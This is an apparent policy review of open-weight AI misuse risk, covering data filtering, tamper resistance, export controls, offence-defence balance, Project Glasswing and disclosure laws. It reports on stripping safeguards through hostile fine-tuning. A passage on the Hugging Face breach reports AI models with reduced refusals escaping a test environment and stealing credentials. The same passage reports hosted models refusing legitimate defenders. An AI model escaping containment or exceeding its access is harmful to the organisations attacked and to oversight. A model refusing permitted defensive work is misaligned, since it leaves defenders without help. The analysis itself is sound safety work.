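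The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about potentially dangerous biology when given no answer choices, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

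Running 10,000 steps costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power needed to reverse this safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, and O'Brien and colleagues consider obtaining that text the real obstacle. The fairly harmless research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its tests. A dangerous collection would require rarer expertise, and an attacker with that expertise would need the model less. Filtering should therefore hold up best against novices and worst against states, but nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

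Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using material the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can search too, so a model that only repeats what it finds may add little. A model that knows the field might still search better and notice errors, as human experts do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

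Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped the models from using passages supplied to them. It worked well alongside filtering, but no defence tested withstood supplied passages combined with hostile fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in specialised biology models, and found that undoing it was about as cheap as they estimate it to be for the *Deep Ignorance* models. These biology models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from ordinary text, and developers typically publish their weights. When the team left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters, the models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing. The cost was almost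 nothing for the smallest models but rose with model size, so filtering may be somewhat harder to undo in larger ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also found that filtering worked better in larger models. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. These ratios measure how little the model learned without further teaching, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. On that second measure, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

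### Making a model harder to retrain

Tamper-resistant training is meant to reduce the effect of later fine-tuning. In one common approach, developers simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to make it less effective. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such methods often claim resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, but that outside testers have broken even the best ones within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on false information about biological threats, but found no convincing evidence that it improved on filtering alone.

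Intervening earlier, during training, has worked better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to bring it back to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

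But 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty books, and far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measured different things, though. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether their models could answer difficult questions.

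### Storing knowledge in removable modules

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model with virology knowledge and one without, unless it trains both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. The research company AE Studio developed the method, called GRAM, with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model is trained on virology papers, most of the learning goes into the virology module, and the general-purpose weights change less or not at all. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned from those papers.

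A developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish the rest and keep the complete version for vetted users. It would still have to protect the complete version from theft.

Roland and colleagues tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used GRAM to give an 800-million-parameter model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well. When they instead used a method that removes knowledge from a finished model, hostile fine-tuning restored almost all of it. A simpler alternative, which attaches small add-ons to a filtered model, matched GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better when half of the training data had no subject labels, a common problem with real data.

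Larger models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents, but they still performed better on the removed subjects than smaller models did. The team has not yet turned a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

The models in these studies are all far smaller than current open models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, announced M4 with 2.7 trillion parameters, almost 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in tests M4 broke published encryption schemes and found many unknown flaws in widely used software. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to give them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. If the restriction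 is only a trained refusal, people would soon remove it once the weights were public. If MiniMax kept the knowledge out of the public version altogether, an attacker would have to put it back.

Keeping hacking knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data would be difficult. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from cyber defence, because the two overlap so much. The evidence for filtering is stronger in biology, where a developer can remove whole areas of specialist knowledge without making the model much worse at other work. Biology is also the field where one successful attacker could do the most harm.

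### What governments can control, from chips to use

Technical measures protect the public only if developers adopt them, and a developer that publishes an unfiltered model cancels much of the benefit of everyone else's filtering. Governments therefore look for points where they can compel developers to act or slow them down. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints".

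Chips are a promising chokepoint because they are physical. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have worked far worse than controls on physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. This rule dates from November 2023, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that it still applies.

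The rule still let Chinese developers rent time on chips in other companies' data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely. That would give defenders more time, if the estimate is right and the new rule closes off all the alternatives.

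The United States has also loosened some of its chip controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China with case-by-case review. Even strict chip controls only slow the development of new models. Published models remain available, and some are small enough to run on a personal device.

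A government could require developers in its jurisdiction to filter their training data. It would have to do so early, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and then have to start again. A cheaper rule would require developers to attack their own model by fine-tuning it before release. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model for which a developer has reported such a test.

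Publication is the last point at which a government can stop the weights from spreading, and the United States has mostly not regulated it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explained that the control did not cover published weights. A developer might therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce certain requirements of the wider rule that contained this control, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

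The White House appears to have made a similar exception in its voluntary review of new models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that the review would examine the cyber risks of the top American models but leave out open-weight ones. They cited three unnamed people, and the White House had not yet published the plan. The exemption made some sense while open models were clearly weaker, but within weeks Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A voluntary American review would not have bound Z.ai, but the exemption still matters for American developers, because a review can prevent harm from an open-weight model only before release.

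A compulsory review might be challenged in court on free-speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first American export control on an AI model. Anthropic could still monitor both models and switch them off. The administration lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government did obtain the safeguards, which no order could have added to copies of a model whose weights were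 already public.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to an account affiliated with state television, the controls would cover the transfer of a model abroad but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, according to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Controlling transfers is a more sensible way to prevent misuse than the American order, because developers lose oversight of a model when they hand over its weights. Whether the controls would reduce misuse depends on whether officials would refuse a dangerous release or mainly want to keep valuable technology in China.

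Governments can press the websites that host model files to take them down. Removing a model from a popular site makes it harder to find, but every existing copy still works. Hosts also have to recognise modified versions, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers can sometimes identify the original model from a modified copy's weights alone. Their methods would help hosts enforce a ban, though mostly against casual users.

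Laws on the use of AI models already cover some dangerous answers. Just Security argues that American controls on military technical data apply to the information itself, whether a person or an AI model produced it. But police can enforce these laws only if they learn of the exchange, and nobody except the user sees what an open-weight model writes on a private computer.

The proposals against Chinese models also act mainly on use. As Amodei objected, a ban on American companies using them would not affect attackers' copies. It could still discourage publication indirectly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. If American customers could not buy those services, publishing would bring in less money. The sanctions Bessent proposed would work in a similar way. Either measure would probably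 take years to change what developers publish, and developers could look for customers in other countries.

### Whether limits only move release abroad

The most common objection to controls on publication is that developers elsewhere will publish similar models. Lawfare cites Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the American order against Anthropic's models, and advertised it as free of borders. The release must have taken months to prepare, so the order cannot have caused it, and GLM-5.2 matched only the closed models of several months earlier. Still, the episode shows that customers who lose an American model can quickly find a weaker replacement.

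The makeup of the open-weight market supports the objection more strongly. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A US-only ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the release of any of these models.

Supporters of controls can reply that few developers are able to train such models from scratch. Many apparent newcomers build on someone else's work. The day after Z.ai's release, for example, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The four models Hedlin names come from four companies, all of which answer to the Chinese government.

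The effect of restricting weight releases depends heavily on which countries take part, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten developers could train a model above some danger threshold, and that each has an independent 30% chance of publishing one within a year. The chance that at least one is published is about 97%. If American law stops five of the developers, the chance falls only to 83%. If Chinese rules stop three more, it falls to 51%. The assumption of independence may be wrong in either direction. Chinese developers might publish more eagerly if American ones had to hold back, or have less to publish if they could no longer distil American models.

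Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how far to restrict the publication of model weights. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster points out that Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict.

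Chinese companies are taking different approaches to releasing weights. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports that the policy restricts the release of weights. In November, however, Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. DeepSeek's policy does little to limit harm if Moonshot releases an equally dangerous model, so a rule for all Chinese developers would be more effective than one company's policy.

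Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This could give businesses and researchers a good alternative to Chinese models and spread techniques such as filtering. But an attacker could still choose an unfiltered model of similar ability, so this policy complements an agreement with China but cannot replace one.

Any such agreement would work best if made early. Just Security doubts that export controls can succeed in the long run when people around the world share and adapt open models, but accepts that they "may buy time". The cost of matching GPT-3 fell about tenfold in roughly two years. If the cost of reproducing today's most dangerous capabilities falls at a similar rate, many more developers will be able to build and publish models that have them, and an agreement among today's few leading companies will cover a shrinking share of those developers.

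## Whether wide access favours defenders or attackers

A model that anyone can download strengthens both attackers and defenders, so its effect on catastrophic misuse depends on which side gains more, and how soon. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines a separate balance for each aim, form of conflict and set of opponents. The same model might therefore help software companies more than hackers, but help bioterrorists more than doctors.

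Attackers start with some advantages in computer security. They need only one flaw that defenders missed, and they can run an unreliable AI tool a hundred times and use the one result that works. A power company, by contrast, can't install a fix that might shut down its grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt them but does not hold attackers back.

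These advantages do not always decide the outcome. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if the defender's services stayed online, defenders' and attackers' success rates did not differ significantly. Every system in these contests had a defender, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any theoretical advantage for defence assumes that companies invest in it.

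### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance between attack and defence by dividing what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack. They then ask how the ratio changes as both sides spend more.

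Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

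They expect a similar pattern when both sides search for unknown flaws in software. At first, extra effort helps the attacker, who finds flaws in places the defender has not checked. Once the defender has checked nearly everything, further effort helps the defender.

In a hypothetical example, a program has ten flaws, each side has the same chance p of finding each one, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

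| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If wide access to better models raised the share of flaws that both sides find from 10% to 50%, attackers would gain, but a further rise to 99% would favour defenders. Timing also matters. If the defender finds 99% of flaws while the attacker still finds 50%, the attacker has only a 5% chance of success, compared with more than 99% with the positions reversed. The attacker's chance also exceeds 99% if both sides find nearly every flaw but the defender repairs only half of those it finds. Better tools for finding flaws therefore protect people only if repairs keep up, and new versions of a program bring new flaws.

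More investment does not favour defence in every field. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it does in missile defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States spent heavily on a missile shield during the Cold War without making one that worked. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spread technology widely where it favours defence and restrict it where it favours catastrophic attacks, as they think it does in biology and critical infrastructure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that judging which side a technology favours is less useful than finding ways to shift the balance towards defence, which is worth doing whichever side is ahead.

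### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should concentrate on using the time they have to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly, as it did for GPT-3, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach permanently must watch a growing number of people.

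Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that real nuclear controls were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

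For cyber attacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She also supports limited delays to open release and better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities will arrive next, because both give defenders more time. She therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about whether limits on access can last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to pursue adaptation alongside restrictions on models.

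The weakness of this plan is that the window may be too short. AISI measured a window of 4 to 7 months for hacking, which is enough time to update a browser but probably not to retrain the staff of every water company. Toner accepts that some windows may be too short, and warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then get no warning from a closed model.

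### Why biology differs from software

After someone finds a flaw in a program, its developers write and publish a patch that every user can copy at almost no cost. But hospitals and factories may wait months to install it because an update could interrupt their work, and attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was.

In an epidemic, doctors first have to notice unusual illness and identify the cause. Scientists then design a vaccine, test it on volunteers and find out whether it is safe, and factories make a separate dose for each person.

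| Stage | Software flaw | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Possible before any attack, by searching the code | Often only after people fall ill |
| Making a remedy | Days to weeks for most patches | Months or years for a vaccine |
| Copying the remedy | Almost free | Requires factories, materials and trained staff |
| Protecting everyone | Slow, because users delay updates | Slow, because health workers must reach each person |

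This difference is why Amodei fears that attackers could make pandemic viruses much faster than anyone could defend against them. In the July statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that defence would take several years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

That example only partly supports him. According to BlueDot, companies developed and licensed the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 ten times faster than any earlier vaccine. Regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Delivering them to most of the world took much longer, so "several years" is fair only if it includes delivery.

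Better AI might shorten the design stage, but it would speed up trials and manufacture less. A defender whose model is better than the attacker's might still not find a remedy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

The best reply to Amodei is that defenders can act before a vaccine exists. Besides DNA screening and disease monitoring, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment. Good masks work even against an airborne virus that nobody has identified. If cases double every week, 100 cases become about 1.6 million in fourteen weeks. If masks and other precautions slow the doubling to every two weeks, they become 12,800 in the same period. These growth rates are invented, but they show how equipment bought in advance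 could give vaccine makers time to develop a vaccine.

DNA screening acts earlier, by stopping an attacker from buying the genetic material for a virus. Its main weakness is that companies check orders against lists of known dangers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 agents and toxins on the main American list, and about 150 once export-controlled items are included. An AI-designed organism might not match any of them. This matters less for novices, who are more likely to copy a known virus than to invent one, but the Belfer Center notes that not all private companies are required to screen orders. An attacker could order from a company that doesn't screen. Toner thought in 2025 that the window for known pathogens had already opened, so governments have been slow to use it.

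Another reply is that very few people attempt such attacks. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do rarely have the biological expertise they would need. This is a good reason to expect few attempts, but AI could supply some of the missing expertise.

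None of these defences requires the public to have a model's weights. Vaccine researchers may benefit from a strong biology model, but a developer can give them supervised access to it. The defensive case for open release is therefore much weaker in biology than in software, where millions of organisations have their own systems to protect.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The choice of partners raises competition concerns, but early access gave defenders the tool before most attackers had anything similar.

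Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reported that partners had so far found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Timing explains part of the shortfall, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

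But there was still a backlog long after those 90 days. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws found by Claude models. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about 12% of those reported. Security firms hired by Anthropic had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94.2% of those real.

Critics doubt that the results are as important as these totals suggest. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw protects users but makes Anthropic's claims hard to check.

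Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's itemised ledger, compared with 629 in the summary. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

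VulnCheck also linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or that early repairs worked, but the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Glasswing also shows how much defenders can do within one preparation window. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Many of the unpatched flaws were probably minor, duplicated or mistaken, but thousands of reports had still not been checked. The dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed.

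An earlier general release of Mythos Preview would have let more organisations search their own code, and companies seem to repair their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. But general release would have given attackers the model while nearly all the flaws were unpatched, and it would not have given volunteer maintainers more time. Glasswing is therefore evidence for delaying the general release of models this good at building exploits, combined with money and staff for repairs. Nobody can say how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because there is no comparable case in which everyone got the model at once.

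Anthropic has since widened access. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company had merged Glasswing and its verification programme for security professionals into three tiers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July breach of Hugging Face is the best-known case in which an open-weight model helped defenders when closed models would not, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms that it did. An autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the security team first tried frontier models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands.

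The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. None of the attacker's data or stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had blocked it, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. To measure the models' hacking ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests. They got out of the test environment through an unknown flaw in software that linked it to the outside. OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models before the two companies made contact. It does not discuss the refusals.

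Hugging Face did this without knowing who the attacker was. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Willison considers the case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models harms security. SANS, a security training organisation, also considers the refusals a more important lesson than the break-in. There is good evidence that a filter can obstruct legitimate defenders in an emergency, and that a downloaded model can be a useful backup. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

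The case is weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was far less capable at hacking than the leading closed models, but it was good enough to analyse an attack by some of the strongest models. Defenders therefore do not need a model as strong as the attacker's for every task. Hugging Face would still have had GLM-5.2 as a backup under a rule that allowed its release but delayed the release of a much stronger hacking model.

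Vetted access to closed models could also have prevented the refusals, if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Anthropic had announced its verification programme in May, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar one after the attack. Such programmes require a defender to send sensitive data to another company. A local model avoids this but needs hardware and skilled staff. Hugging Face has both, but a small hospital might find it easier to get emergency help from a closed developer that had agreed in advance to provide it.

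## What disclosure laws require and what overseers learn

Officials can prepare for a dangerous capability only if they learn about it in time, and the developer usually learns first. Disclosure laws make developers share some of what they know. But several of these laws grew out of concerns about copyright and privacy and have little to do with catastrophic misuse.

### What each law requires

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The EU AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links such rules mainly to worries about data quality, privacy and copyright.

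California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York framework as identical to California's. The EU AI Act has separate safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

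| Law | What developers publish | What goes only to government | What they may withhold from the public | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
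| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Summaries of internal risks every three months; serious incidents within 72 hours | Same grounds as SB 53 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York |
| AB 2013 (California) | Summary of datasets, including sources, processing, copyright and personal information | Nothing | No standard format, so developers largely choose the level of detail | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians |
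| EU AI Act, data summary | Summary of training data on an official template | Nothing extra | Detail that would reveal trade secrets | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU |
| EU AI Act, safety duties | Little beyond the data summary | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Most of the safety information | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |

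California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York copied, clearly includes biological misuse, because it covers expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directed a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid might fall outside the definition, even if the model did most of the work.

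The definition also excludes information that the public can already get from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an existing open-weight model gives the same one. For information, California's baseline is in effect what people could find without foundation models, so the standard does not loosen each time someone publishes a stronger model.

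### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Both California laws have applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. In the EU, the duty to publish a data summary began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking it until August 2026.

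Congress has not passed an equivalent disclosure law. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for the largest models. Its effect on misuse would depend on whether the agency asked about dangerous capabilities or mainly about data.

Other federal proposals would override the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also displace state rules, but Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would be stronger than any power SB 53 or the RAISE Act gives state officials. Preemption would therefore reduce oversight only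 if the federal replacement were weaker than the state laws it removed.

The state laws may also be challenged in court. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

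On 7 December, California legislators introduced AB 1. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects it to bring SB 53, the state's existing law, "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

### From a published document to a safer model

Disclosure reduces misuse only through a series of steps. Suppose a developer reports how it tested whether its model refuses questions about viruses. A biosecurity specialist reads the report and notices that the developer never tried rephrasing the questions. A regulator or a journalist then presses the company, and the company fixes the safeguard. If each of the four steps happened 70% of the time, disclosure would fix only about a quarter of such gaps (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24).

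The first step can fail because the law asks for the wrong information, which Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data needs a way to search that data, and none of the policies they studied requires one. The data summaries have a similar weakness when overseers try to assess misuse risk. A developer could say in its AB 2013 summary that it filtered out papers on dangerous viruses, but overseers would still not know whether the filter worked. To find out, they would need test results like those in *Deep Ignorance*, or access to the data itself.

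SB 53 requires more relevant information, since large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. But developers write the summaries and can redact them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the level of detail required in safety frameworks as a question California still has to settle.

Someone competent then has to read what developers publish. Shen and colleagues doubt that ordinary consumers can understand AI disclosures, and compare them to the paperwork for American home loans, which overwhelms borrowers with 50 different forms. They recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for others. Government agencies have few AI experts, and Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

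Even a skilled reader may be unable to share the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR extensive access, but the assessment reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers knew where they had to trust METR's judgement. The assessment did not concern misuse, but a law that allows redaction for trade secrets could produce the same result in a report on biological risk.

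Enforcement is another weak point. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect cases to proceed under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest summary could expose a developer to an expensive copyright suit, so a company might rationally publish very little. The EU's maximum fines are much larger, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

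Disclosures can be inaccurate when officials rarely check them, as American food labels show. In random samples taken in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. A summary of an AI model's training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because a model can learn from a document without reproducing it.

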